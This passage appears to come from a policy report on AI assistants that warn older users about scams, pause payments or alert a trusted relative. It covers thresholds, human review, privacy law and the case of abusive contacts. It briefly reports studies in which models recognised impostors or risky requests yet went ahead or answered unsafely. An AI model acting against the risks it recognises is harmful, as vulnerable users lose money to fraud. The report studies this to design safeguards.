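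In 71% of those conversations, GPT-5.5 did respond to the scattered hints by at least suggesting support, but the support workers usually wanted something firmer. Peart and colleagues didn't test fraud, and they turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped. Their percentages measure weak responses but not false alarms, so a model that set aside every task to address the user's safety would have scored perfectly.

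Models can also give unsafe responses to requests they can identify as risky. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 500 requests that could be risky for an older person, covering health and privacy as well as money. Depending on the model, between 10% and 77% of responses were unsafe by the researchers' standard. Yet when asked whether each request was risky, most models flagged at least 60% of the requests, and the best flagged 95%.

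That standard is strict because a response failed unless it explicitly acknowledged the risk to an older person. A clear scam warning could fail for not mentioning age, though many users would prefer one that didn't. The gap still suggests a simple improvement, which is to have separate software check for scams while the assistant helps the user. General-purpose safety filters aren't good enough for this, since the five Fan and colleagues tested caught only 6% to 38% of the risky requests.

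### What trained bank staff achieve

Bank tellers have been trying to stop these payments for years, and a large trial in 2018 tested whether training helps. AARP tried BankSafe, the program Gunther runs, with 1,816 employees of 82 banks and credit unions. BankSafe is a free online course in which staff play a teller dealing with an older customer whom someone is trying to cheat. Virginia Tech researchers compared those who took the course with a control group over six months.

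AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports that staff with BankSafe training stopped $900,915 from leaving customers' accounts, or $865 per employee, compared with $54,384, or $70 per employee, for untrained staff. The trained staff also reported more than four times as many suspected cases.

A single case may account for much of the difference. The results in Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* include one customer who avoided losing $500,000, more than half of the trained group's total. Without that customer, the trained staff would have saved about $385 each, still more than five times as much as the others.

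AARP doesn't say whether it assigned staff to the course at random, so keener employees or branches may have ended up in the trained group. It also doesn't say how many of the reports were mistaken or how many legitimate payments staff delayed. Gunther also co-wrote the research report on her program. The trial is good evidence that trained people can stop some thefts, but an AI company can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

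A case from Columbus, Ohio, shows the training in practice. A woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She was shaken, refused a check or a wire transfer, and couldn't describe the boat. The branch manager took her into an office and talked with her for 20 minutes, until she explained that a sheriff had called to say she would be arrested for missing jury duty. The manager asked why the police would want cash in a cryptocurrency machine. Then she had the woman fetch her phone from her car, where the "sheriff" had been on hold for 40 minutes.

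The manager could see that the woman was frightened, and the woman needed the bank's help to get the cash. An assistant usually has neither advantage. But it can ask the same questions, and the woman may tell it about the sheriff while she is still at home.

### A ladder of responses

An assistant has many options between saying nothing and texting a user's daughter. For the woman with the "safe account", the options could be as follows.

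1. Ask a plain question, such as "Did someone contact you and ask you to move this money?"
2. Explain the scam. Banks don't ask customers to move savings to a safe account, and callers who do are thieves.
3. Slow things down by asking her to hang up and wait before she does anything else.
4. Suggest that she call someone, such as her daughter Anna or the bank on the number printed on her card.
5. Offer to send the message, by drafting a text to Anna that she can approve with one tap.
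6. Alert the contact, if she has agreed to this in advance.
7. Report the case to an agency such as Adult Protective Services.

In the first four steps, nobody else learns anything unless she tells them, and in the fifth she approves the message herself. The evidence for most of the steps is limited, and much of it comes from banks.

Simple questions have stopped some thefts. KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes a 76-year-old woman in Rhode Island whom a fake investigator told to move about $250,000 out of her investments. He had her say that her family was buying real estate, but that plan failed when her financial adviser asked for details of the property. Nobody at another customer's bank noticed anything odd about $9,000 for a new kitchen, and the money went to a scammer. Questions work best when the false story needs details that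 the victim doesn't have.

Explaining the scam has better support. In a survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 9% of people who already knew about the scam lost money, compared with 34% of those who didn't. People who follow news about fraud may be more careful anyway, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. A general warning sent in advance seems to do little. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* found that a mass message had no significant effect on fraud.

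Warnings during the scam may work better. In a simulated scam call in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), people who got live warnings from a language model at each stage became more suspicious than those who got one alert or none. But participants knew in advance that the call might be a scam, and the experiment measured suspicion instead of money lost.

A banking consultant quoted in American Banker's *Banks urged to 'shift left' to fight elder fraud* advises staff to talk about how skilled today's scammers are rather than how vulnerable the customer is. An assistant could easily do the same.

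Slowing down gives people time to notice that something is wrong. Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that National Australia Bank customers abandoned payments worth A$26 million in one December after seeing an alert. The figure comes from the bank. Some of those payments were surely legitimate, and customers may have made some of them later.

A short delay may not be enough for someone who fully believes the scammer. American Banker describes an 87-year-old widow who tried to move $250,000 out of her retirement account. The retirement company TIAA suspended the transfer, which upset her. Persuading her to cancel it took three and a half weeks and help from the sheriff, Adult Protective Services and the FBI.

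Talking to someone seems to help. Of the people in the survey who responded to a scammer, those who discussed the offer with nobody were significantly more likely to lose money. Some of the others may have called a friend because they were already suspicious, and that suspicion, rather than the call, may have protected them. Still, suggesting that the user talk to someone has little downside, and it directly counters a scammer's instruction to tell nobody.

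Offering to send the message helps because a frightened or forgetful woman may agree that she should call Anna and then not do it. If the assistant writes the text, she only has to approve it, and she stays in control. If she accepts, the company doesn't need to send an alert.

The evidence on alerting a contact is indirect and mixed. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey, 51% of people who said that an organization had stepped in avoided losing money. The figure for everyone who responded to a scammer works out to about 57%. This comparison is unfair to the organizations, because they usually step in when someone is about to pay. But the survey does not prove that outside help improved anyone's chances, and it asked about cashiers and bank staff, not relatives.

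*I Don't Think It's a Scam* (2026) analyzed posts about elder fraud on Reddit and the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba. Family members often recognized the fraud but couldn't stop it, and the older person went on trusting the scammer. Relatives who stopped a scam with one phone call have less reason to post about it, so the forums probably make families look less effective than they are. Even so, an alert should tell the contact what they can do, for example by including the bank's fraud number and suggesting a visit in person.

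Reporting to an agency is the least promising step when money is about to leave the account. The same forum study found that police declined to help 63% of the time, and Adult Protective Services usually takes weeks. The widow's case from TIAA shows that the authorities can help when a victim won't believe anyone else and somebody has already stopped the payment. In most cases, the trusted contact can find out what happened and then decide whether to report it.

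The assistant doesn't have to try every step in order. If the woman says her taxi to the bank is outside, it should explain the scam at once. It also shouldn't warn her about every small purchase, because people stop noticing frequent warnings. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people a tool that flagged problems with chatbots' answers, such as flattery or overconfidence. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of the risks, but their behavior hadn't clearly changed.

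### Assistants that can pause their own actions

If the woman's assistant can fill in the transfer form or send the payment, it can also decline or wait when she asks it to do so, much as a brokerage can place a temporary hold.

Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a phone warning that appears when someone opens a participating banking app while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown number. The user can end the call with one tap, but has to wait 30 seconds to continue. Google says the pause helps break the scammer's "spell". The combination of the call, the shared screen and the banking app is suspicious enough to trigger the warning without the phone analyzing the conversation.

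An assistant could use a similarly simple rule, such as waiting a day before making a first payment to anyone above an amount the user chose at setup. The rule would apply whether or not the assistant recognized a scam, which matters because models don't always act on what they recognize. When Xu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 mini complete transcripts, it identified 31 of 60 cases in which the other person was an impostor or had no authority, but chose to continue in all 60.

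The assistant has to tell the user that it has paused the payment and why. If it faked a technical fault, she would try another way to pay and have no reason to trust it later. Her regular bills should go through, as they do under FINRA's rules, and she should be able to cancel the payment at any time. Someone buying a used car from a stranger will find the delay annoying, so the assistant could shorten it once the buyer has checked the seller through an independent source.

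Pausing a payment reveals nothing to anyone else, so it makes sense to pause on much weaker evidence than an alert would need. The main weakness of pausing is still that she can pay through her bank instead.

### A rule for when to alert

A company can choose how sure it must be before sending an alert by comparing the harm the alert would prevent with the harm of a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the concern is real, B the harm an alert is expected to prevent if it is real, and C the harm an alert does if it is not.

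Over many similar cases, alerts prevent an average harm of p × B and cause an average harm of (1 − p) × C. An alert is worthwhile when the harm prevented is greater:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

Suppose that losing her savings would do the woman 20 units of harm, and that alerting Anna would have a 50% chance of preventing it. Then B is 10. If a false alarm does 5 units of harm, the threshold is 5/(10 + 5), or one in three, so the company should alert Anna if it thinks the chance that the woman is being scammed is higher than that.

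In the earlier examples of software that looks for cognitive decline, 47% of flags were correct when the software looked for any impairment, and 14% were correct when it looked for new decline. With the same stakes, only the flags for any impairment would justify an alert. With 100 alerts based on those flags, the company would prevent 470 units of harm and cause 265. With 100 alerts based on flags for new decline, it would prevent 140 and cause 430.

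But the figure of 10 for B is based on an imminent loss that Anna can prevent. If the company tells her only that her mother seems forgetful, there is no transfer to stop, and the benefit is perhaps an earlier visit to a doctor. A false alarm may also do more harm, because the family may doubt the mother's judgment for years. If B were 2 and C were 8, the threshold would be 80%, and even the 47% flags would fall far short.

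The table applies the formula to several decisions. The units are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Decision | Harm prevented if the concern is real (B) | Harm if it is false (C) | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a question about a large transfer | 2 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Pause the assistant's own payment for a day | 6 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Alert the contact about a large transfer after a warning has failed | 10 | 5 | 33% |
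| Alert the contact about the same transfer without warning the user | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Alert the contact about a small gift card | 0.5 | 5 | 91% |
| Alert the contact about suspected decline | 2 | 8 | 80% |

The two rows about alerts for a large transfer show why it is usually better to warn the user first. Suppose a warning alone would stop 60% of these losses. An alert sent without a warning then adds protection only against the other 40%, so B falls from 10 to 4 and the threshold rises to 56%. If the assistant warns her and she still means to pay, B returns to 10.

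Her response to the warning also changes p. The concern may disappear if she explains that the new account is her own and she opened it at a branch last week, but p rises sharply if she replies that the bank told her not to discuss it.

The formula has other weaknesses. The company doesn't know p for an individual user. At best it knows how often similar flags have been right, which it can learn only by following up past alerts. It can't use a model's stated 90% confidence as p unless about 90% of such statements have proved correct. B also depends on whether Anna will see the message in time.

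C is harder still, because it includes harm to more than one person. The woman may feel humiliated. Anna may leave work in a panic and take the next alert less seriously. Many contacts will already be under strain. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (Shi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that at least one in three family caregivers of people with dementia has clinical depression. Even a correct alert can embarrass the user, and the company should subtract that harm from B.

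People will disagree about these values, and the user's view should count most. At setup, the company could ask her whether she would rather have an unnecessary call from Anna or risk a missed scam. That would be easier for her than choosing a percentage.

### What a human reviewer adds

The company could have an employee check each flag before alerting anyone, as OpenAI does for suicide risk. A reviewer may notice that the user is writing a crime novel, or that the "new friend" is a neighbor she has known for months.

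Suppose reviewers discard 80% of false flags and, by mistake, 10% of correct ones. Among the flags that were right 14% of the time, the share of correct flags would rise to 42%, enough to pass the 33% threshold. Reviewers might manage this with scams, because they can compare the user's story with known tricks. They are much less likely to manage it with cognitive decline, where experienced physicians disagree even after watching a patient on video.

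Software can do some of the checking first. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting threats of self-harm or violence. A quick classifier screens every message and passes any it flags to a slower model that reasons about context. In tests on simulated conversations, the system caught 92% of the risky ones and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which sells digital health care.

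Their study also shows that experts don't always agree on whether a flag is correct. When the researchers counted a conversation as risky if any one of the psychologists reviewing it thought so, 84% of the system's flags for violence were correct. When they required a majority, the figure fell to 55%. The psychologists also agreed only moderately on whether a response was suitably strong. An AI company should therefore have two people review a sample of the same cases to find out how much its alerts depend on who is on duty.

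Even if a review meets OpenAI's target of an hour, it may be too slow to help a scam victim. The company could review urgent cases first, and the assistant can warn the user without waiting for the review. If the review is late, the company has to either send an unchecked alert or let the payment go ahead. It should agree with the user at setup on which to do.

The number of reviewers a company needs depends mostly on how many conversations its software checks. A company with 12 million older users who each have 200 conversations a year would need about 6,000 full-time reviewers if the software checked every conversation. It would need about 200 if the software checked only the one in 100 that involved sending money to someone new. Both estimates are based on the error rates that Adnan and colleagues found and ten minutes for each review.

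A review also means that a stranger reads part of a private conversation. With false alarms as common as in these examples, that will happen to many people who were never in danger. The company can limit the intrusion by hiding the user's name and showing the reviewer only the messages about the payment. But a short extract can mislead if it leaves out an earlier message that explains the payment. A reasonable compromise is to let reviewers open more of the conversation if they record why they need it.

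The reviewer should decide only whether the event looks like exploitation, and should keep any opinion about the user's memory out of the alert unless the user agreed to alerts about that too.

### Whether to tell the user first

Warning the user before sending an alert, as OpenAI does, gives her a chance to correct a mistake. It is also more honest, because otherwise she might first learn from her daughter that the company has been discussing her.

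In fraud cases, the scammer may be listening. The fake investigator in Rhode Island called his victim every morning to ask where she was going. Scammers coach victims often enough that TIAA now uses AI to search transcripts of customers' calls for answers that sound scripted. Even if the woman doesn't remove Anna as her contact, a scammer who hears that an alert is coming could have her text Anna that everything is fine.

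Alerting Anna secretly would avoid this problem but create a worse one. A user who found out could no longer be sure what the assistant was doing without her knowledge, and might stop telling it about callers. The user would also have no chance to point out that the company was wrong.

The assistant can reduce the risk by trying to get her off the phone with the caller before it mentions Anna. It could ask whether she is on the phone now and, if so, tell her to hang up and call the bank on the number on her card. A coached victim may lie about being on the phone, but the Columbus case suggests that a pointed question can still start her thinking. For example, the assistant could ask why a bank's fraud department would need to stay on the line while she talks to her own assistant.

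A better solution is to let the user choose the timing in advance. By default, the company would warn her first and alert Anna only if the warning failed. She could also agree at setup that, if the company suspects a scam in progress, it will tell her and Anna at the same time. She would then know about the alert, and the scammer would have no time to interfere. But she couldn't correct a mistake before Anna heard about it, so the company should use this option only when a payment seems imminent and p is well above the threshold.

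## What an alert costs in privacy

Even if the woman agreed to an alert and knows it is coming, she loses some privacy. Software has to analyze her conversations to detect a problem, an employee may read some of them, and then her daughter Anna learns something about her. The monitoring affects every user the company checks, including the great majority who will never need an alert. Far fewer people have a family member alerted, but an alert can change how a family treats someone for years.

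### Monitoring and review

AI companies already reserve broad rights over what users type. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the published policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. All five companies allow human reviewers to read users' conversations, but only Gemini's interface warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. The comparison doesn't show how often anyone reads a chat, because it relies on published documents.

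Looking for scams adds fairly little to the loss of privacy, since the assistant has to process a request about a transfer in order to answer it. Looking for cognitive decline adds more, because it creates new information. The woman never told the assistant that her memory was failing, but a classifier would score her for it, along with every healthy user.

A dementia score could outlast the conversation that produced it. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* describes a company that may keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the scores from its safety software for seven. If a company kept dementia scores that long, a relative contesting a user's will might try to get the user's score as evidence. The company could avoid much of this risk by running extra monitoring only for users who have named a contact, and by deleting each score within days unless it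 leads to a review.

A review also exposes other people. A conversation about the woman's savings may mention her grandson's debts or her sister's divorce, and neither of them agreed to the review. The reviewer may also work for an outside contractor. Christakis found that users usually can't tell who has access to their chats, and recommends that companies either notify users when sending a conversation for review or give them a record of who has had access. OpenAI already notifies users before reviewing a possible trusted contact case.

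### What the contact learns

OpenAI's alerts leave out the conversation, but the contact still learns that the user discussed suicide. Anna would learn from a scam alert with equally few details that a stranger may have reached her mother, and probably that a warning didn't convince her mother. Three such alerts in a year would make Anna wonder about her mother's judgment, even if the company never mentioned it.

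The invitation can also reveal private information if the feature doesn't have a neutral name. If a company called it "memory support", Anna would learn from the invitation that her mother was worried about her own memory, long before any alert.

A message about suspected decline reveals much more, because it is health information that other people can act on. In many US states, relatives can ask the licensing agency to re-examine a driver. Insurers that sell long-term care coverage often refuse applicants who show signs of cognitive impairment. A woman of 62 who runs a shop with her brother could lose her say in the business if he gets the alert. US disability law limits how many employers can act on such a suspicion, but it does little to protect her if her brother stops consulting her. In the earlier example of software that looked for any impairment, 53% of the flags were wrong, so many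 of the people who suffered these losses would have no impairment.

### What older people hide from their children

Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found older people working hard to keep their children from being the first to know, though many people assume children should be. They studied ten pairs, each consisting of an older adult with a lower income and a friend, neighbor or relative who helped them without pay. The older adults were 64 to 86 and reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing, though only one had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The researchers interviewed each pair three times, about a week apart, to ask what had become of the previous week's plans.

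The older adults decided who knew what. A neighbor who drove someone to an appointment usually learned the time and address but not the reason. Many participants told friends about needs they hid from their adult children.

One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and needed help getting dressed every day because of a catheter. Her next-door neighbor came over each morning, other friends filled in, and she left her front door unlocked for them. She hid this from her son. He had a full-time job and three college-age children, and he was already annoyed that she didn't call him more often. She told the researchers she wanted to stay independent of him for as long as she could.

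An alert to that son could undo an arrangement she had built with care. Another participant left checks, cash and a note of personal details by the front door for neighbors who ran errands to the bank. If the participant described this to an assistant, it might look like exploitation. It might also give a thief an easy opportunity, and the company couldn't tell from the conversation whether the arrangement was safe.

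The secrecy harmed participants, who skipped meals, canceled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings they could trip over. Lee and colleagues think that help was delayed because both sides avoided discussing the decline. They suggest that an AI system could first send a small practical request to someone nearby, and only later send a brief summary to family farther away.

That suggestion is untested, and the researchers deliberately didn't ask participants about AI. Only one of the ten helpers was an adult child, so the study provides little evidence of what sons and daughters would want. Still, the study gives companies a good reason not to suggest a user's next of kin as the default contact. A neighbor who already knows about the catheter may be able to help sooner and with less embarrassment.

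### Whom the assistant should work for

People may accept more sharing with their families as their cognition declines. In *Dynamic Agent Affiliation*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whom an AI agent should work for when an older person and a caregiver want different things. They interviewed 18 healthy older adults, 10 older adults with early cognitive decline, and the main caregivers of those 10. Participants looked at storyboards of possible conflicts. In one, an agent goes with a woman to an appointment, and her son later asks it what happened.

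Both groups expected the agent to work for the older person at first and then gradually more for the caregiver. Healthy participants wanted it to make decisions as they would, while those with decline preferred it to decide as their caregivers would. The people with decline were willing to give up some privacy to be safer and to make things easier for their caregivers. Participants without children were more willing to hand control to the agent itself.

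This seems to conflict with what Lee and colleagues found, but Chang and colleagues asked people to react to an imagined future, while Lee and colleagues asked what people were doing that week. Someone can sincerely agree that her daughter should take over eventually and still believe, every week, that the time hasn't come.

A later study from the same research group, *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), proposes that the agent begin as a tool, become a coach and then an advocate, and eventually also advise the adult children, using what it has learned about their parent over the years. The researchers leave open how the agent could advise the children and advocate for their parent at the same time.

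The proposal is seriously flawed for a trusted contact feature because the woman may have told the assistant things at 70 when it was working on her behalf, and at 80 it would use them to advise Anna. Someone would also have to decide when she had declined enough for the assistant to start working for Anna, and neither software nor physicians make that judgment reliably. A company should leave that decision to the user. She could widen what Anna hears whenever she likes, but the assistant shouldn't start working for Anna because a score went up.

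### Comfort with sharing through a voice assistant

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 80 people online, aged 65 to 80, to talk with a voice assistant for three days about their health, memories and social lives. The participants also rated how comfortable they were with sharing seven kinds of data, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable).

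Comfort averaged 5.50 when the assistant used the data itself, 5.28 when it passed the data to a clinician, and 5.05 when it passed the data to a care partner, such as a relative or a home aide. People were most comfortable sharing basic facts such as their age (5.89). Voice recordings (4.90) and reminiscences (4.59) were among the types of data they were least comfortable sharing.

The researchers draw on contextual integrity, a theory that privacy depends on whether information reaches appropriate people, given what it is about and why it is being shared. By that standard, a woman who tells an assistant about a lonely evening hasn't agreed to let her daughter hear about it. Viranda and colleagues recommend letting users set separate permissions for what the AI may use and what it may pass on, and change them later. For example, a user could let the assistant use her sleep data but keep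 it out of summaries for her family.

The differences in comfort were small, and even sharing with care partners scored above the midpoint. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by the assistant on the third, so an extra day's familiarity may explain part of the gap. The questions were also hypothetical and concerned personalized support, not a warning that something was wrong. Most participants had used AI chatbots before and reported fairly good everyday thinking. The researchers caution against applying the results to people with mild cognitive impairment.

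### Whether people say less

If users expect the company to tell their families, they may stop confiding in the assistant. Tech Policy Press' *The Risks of the Observer Effect From Being Watched by AI* describes a study in which some people who knew that researchers were monitoring their social media posted less often and expressed fewer emotions. Similarly, a participant in Meng and colleagues' study didn't dare say everything to a system that recorded him.

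Other evidence suggests that many people confide in chatbots without guarding their privacy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more with chatbots that seemed empathetic, and most said they did nothing to protect their privacy when talking to them. A few kept to typing because they thought they would reveal too much by voice. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, so some of this openness may come from not knowing who can read a chat. A clear explanation of alerts would tell people who can, and might make them more guarded.

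None of these studies involved a chatbot that could alert a relative. But a hypothetical example shows how many users would have to stop confiding in an assistant to cancel the benefit of alerts. Suppose that 100 users would tell an assistant about a scam if it never alerted anyone, and that its warnings would save 60 of them. Suppose also that alerts would save half of those whom warnings fail to convince. Warnings and alerts together would then save 80% of the users who spoke up. At that rate, 75 users would have to speak up for the assistant to save 60. If alerts made more than 25 of the 100 users keep quiet, the assistant would save fewer people than it would without alerts.

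A loss that large seems unlikely among people who chose the feature for themselves, though it is more plausible in a romance scam, where the victim may be hiding the relationship from her family. Alerts about memory problems have much less benefit to make up for what users would stop disclosing. A woman who got lost on her way home might mention it to an assistant, which could suggest that she see a doctor. If she expected Anna to hear about it, she might not mention it, and then she wouldn't get that advice.

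A company could measure how a trusted-contact feature affects what users disclose by offering it to a randomly chosen group first, then comparing how often that group and everyone else mention problems with money or memory.

### What US communications law allows

Brokerages know that their privacy rule, Regulation S-P, permits calls to a trusted contact, but AI companies have no such assurance. The federal law most likely to restrict their alerts is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. According to the text published by FindLaw, a company that offers the public an electronic communication service or a remote computing service may not reveal the contents of users' stored communications to anyone unless an exception applies.

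*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that the Act covers AI companies and that both prompts and replies are "contents". The term includes information about the substance or meaning of a communication. An alert that someone may be cheating the woman would therefore probably reveal contents even without quoting her. A message that only asks Anna to call is harder to classify.

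The most useful exception is consent, which lets a company reveal contents if the person who sent them lawfully agrees. The emergency exception allows disclosure only to government bodies, and only when the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. It doesn't let the company tell Anna anything, and it doesn't cover the loss of her mother's savings. A company can also tell the police about an apparent crime if it came across the evidence inadvertently, but this doesn't cover scams found by software that searches for them.

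This could also affect reports to Adult Protective Services, a government body. Federal law might forbid an employee from passing on the conversation, even in a state that requires everyone to report exploitation. A company could reduce the conflict by asking users at setup whether it may report suspected exploitation to an agency as well as to their contact.

The Act is looser about records that don't reveal contents, which a company may give to anyone except the government. It wouldn't stop a company from telling Anna that her mother hadn't logged in for a week, though other laws or the company's own privacy promises might.

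The Act may not apply to AI companies at all. Pfefferkorn notes that federal agents cited it when seeking a warrant for OpenAI's records, but concedes that they may have copied the wording from a template. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that a panel of lawyers agreed the Act probably covers many chatbots. But in 2024 a California appeals court ruled that Meta and Snap fell outside the Act because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The same reasoning could exclude the five chatbot companies that Christakis studied, because they all train on consumers' chats by default.

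The California Supreme Court took up the case, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged it to rule that the Act still applies to such companies (*Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County*, 2025). The state court's decision won't bind federal courts. A company with the user's clear consent can send an alert under either reading of the Act.

### Whether inferred decline is health data

The main US medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers health care providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it generally doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot. Washington State passed the My Health My Data Act in 2023 partly to fill that gap. The act protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future health, and expressly includes health information that a company infers from other data, even with machine learning. A dementia score based on the woman's vocabulary would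 almost certainly count.

Under the Washington law, a company needs consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer asked for. It needs separate consent to share the data, with a similar exception. Agreeing to general terms of use doesn't count as consent. Consumers can withdraw their consent, ask the company to delete the data, and sue under the state's consumer protection law.

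The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals their health status. The EU's highest court has interpreted the rules on sensitive data broadly. In 2024, it held that orders for pharmacy medicines were health data even when it was only likely, not certain, that the customer would take them. A score indicating that a user probably has dementia would very likely be health data too, even if it was wrong.

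The GDPR generally requires companies to get explicit consent to use health data in this way. It has an exception for protecting someone's life, but for health data the exception applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. Users must also be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. A European user therefore couldn't give binding advance consent to alerts about her memory.

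A suspected scam is not in itself health information, so a company might have another legal basis for that alert. In exceptional cases, OpenAI justifies using the contact's details by the need to protect someone whose life or physical safety is seriously threatened. A threat to someone's savings wouldn't meet that test. If a scam alert also includes the fact that the user keeps forgetting the assistant's warnings, it contains information about her health, and the stricter rules are likely to apply.

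### Ways to limit what an alert reveals

A company can combine several designs, each of which protects something different.

| Design | What it protects | What it costs the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wording | Details of the conversation | Anna may not know what happened |
| Topics the user chooses | Subjects the user has ruled out | Anna hears nothing about other problems |
| A different contact for each topic | The rest of the user's life from each contact | Nobody may see how the problems fit together |
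| Detection on the user's device | The result, which the company never receives | No employee checks the alert before Anna gets it |
| A log the user can read | The user's ability to find and challenge mistakes | Very little |

With fixed wording, an employee can't reveal too much by accident, but a message that is too vague wastes time. If Anna only learns that her mother might like a call, she may wait until after work. The company could write one message for each topic and level of urgency. For a suspected scam, it might say that someone may be pressuring her mother to send money, and ask Anna to call now. Her mother could then decide whether to share the conversation with her, perhaps by tapping a button.

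Choosing topics lets the woman accept alerts about scams and refuse those about memory. The company shouldn't preselect any topics, because people often keep default settings. But she can't foresee everything. If she had agreed only to scam alerts and an infection suddenly left her confused, the assistant could urge her to get medical help, but the company couldn't tell Anna.

Choosing different contacts for different problems fits how Lee and colleagues' participants already managed their lives. For example, a woman could have scam alerts go to a neighbor across the hall, who could knock on her door within minutes, and health alerts go to her sister. But if the neighbor knows only about a scam and the sister knows only about a missed appointment, neither may realize how much help the woman needs. Relatives also tell each other things, so the separation may not last.

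If the assistant runs on the company's servers, detection on the phone keeps only the conclusion private, because the company still receives every word of the conversation. Running the whole assistant on the phone would protect the conversation too, but phones can run only fairly small models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the two smallest open models were the worst at telling rental scams from genuine offers, so Anna's assistant would probably raise more false alarms or miss more real scams.

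Christakis also describes servers that process a conversation without letting the company read it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp both aim to do this with specialized hardware and encryption. For sensitive subjects such as health, Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" in which the company would not train on the chats, would delete them quickly, and would let people read them only in defined exceptions that leave a record. For a suspected scam, the assistant could ask the woman to release just the messages about the payment to a reviewer. If she refused, the company could follow the choice she made at setup for cases where a review comes too late.

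A log would show her what the software flagged, which messages an employee read, and what the company told Anna and when. She could use it to correct a mistake and explain it to her daughter, though it can't take back an alert. It would also remind a forgetful user that Anna is her contact. The company should put a plain summary where she will see it, because someone who struggles with menus won't find a log buried in the settings. Anyone else who uses her phone could read the log too, so it should leave out the text of the conversation and require her passcode.

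## When the contact is the abuser

A passcode won't keep a log private from a son who set up his mother's phone. If he is also her trusted contact and is taking her money, every alert goes to the person she most needs protection from.

### Who takes the money

US banks and money-transfer companies must report suspected crimes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has the most detailed breakdown of suspects. The CFPB read a random sample of 1,051 reports filed between April 2013 and September 2017.

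In the webinar *Elder Financial Exploitation Suspicious Activity Report, Issues and Trends* (2019), CFPB analysts broke down reports of elder financial exploitation by the suspect's relationship to the victim. The suspect was a stranger in half of the reports and someone the victim knew in 36%. The relationship was unclear in about 14%. Relatives were probably suspects in about 25% of all reports, though the analysts' wording could also mean 25% of the reports with a known suspect.

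Fiduciaries, people with authority to manage another person's money, were suspects in about 7% of reports, but those cases cost victims the most. The group includes people with a power of attorney, guardians and trustees, and the CFPB didn't count them separately.

| Suspect | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | $17,000 | $8,500 |
| Anyone the victim knew | $50,200 | $23,200 |
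| Relative | $42,700 | $24,900 |
| Caregiver outside the family | $57,800 | $21,800 |
| Fiduciary | $83,600 | $33,800 |

The groups overlap, since a son with a power of attorney is both a relative and a fiduciary. The averages also leave out cases where the bank stopped part of the theft. Only about 74 reports in the sample involved a fiduciary, and perhaps 30 of those counted toward the average, so the true average for fiduciaries could be quite different.

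Someone with access to an account can keep taking money from it. When the suspect was a relative, the suspicious activity lasted 197 days on average, compared with 120 days across all reports.

Strangers account for a much larger share of cases in newer data. FinCEN's *Elder Financial Exploitation* covers 155,415 reports filed between June 2022 and June 2023. About 80% concerned scams by strangers, and 20% theft by someone the victim knew and trusted. Adult children were the suspects in nearly 40% of the thefts, or about 8% of all reports. Paid caregivers, such as nurses and home aides, were the next most common suspects.

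AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, estimates that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation (AARP, 2023). It attributes $20.3 billion of that, or 72%, to friends, relatives, caregivers and others the victim knows, and $8 billion to strangers.

### Why the sources disagree

AARP tried to include unreported thefts in its total. It estimates that 87.5% of older people exploited by someone they know never tell the authorities, compared with about a third of those exploited by a stranger. If FinCEN's data missed cases at the same rates, the 20% of its reports that involve known people would represent about 57% of actual cases. The true share must be lower, because banks can report a suspicious withdrawal even if the customer never complains. AARP's total also comes from a model, and could be far off if more victims report than AARP assumes.

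Different types of financial firm also encounter different crimes. A son who has his mother's debit card, for example, doesn't need to send her to wire money. In the CFPB's sample, the victim knew 66% of the suspects in reports from banks and credit unions, but only 2% in reports from money-transfer companies.

That doesn't explain why strangers account for a bigger share of FinCEN's data, since banks filed 72% of those reports. Scams may have grown faster than theft by relatives. Many of the newer reports also involve strangers breaking into accounts. Two banks filed a third of the total, so their reporting practices could shift the result. FinCEN warns that more reports about scams don't necessarily mean that scams are more common than theft.

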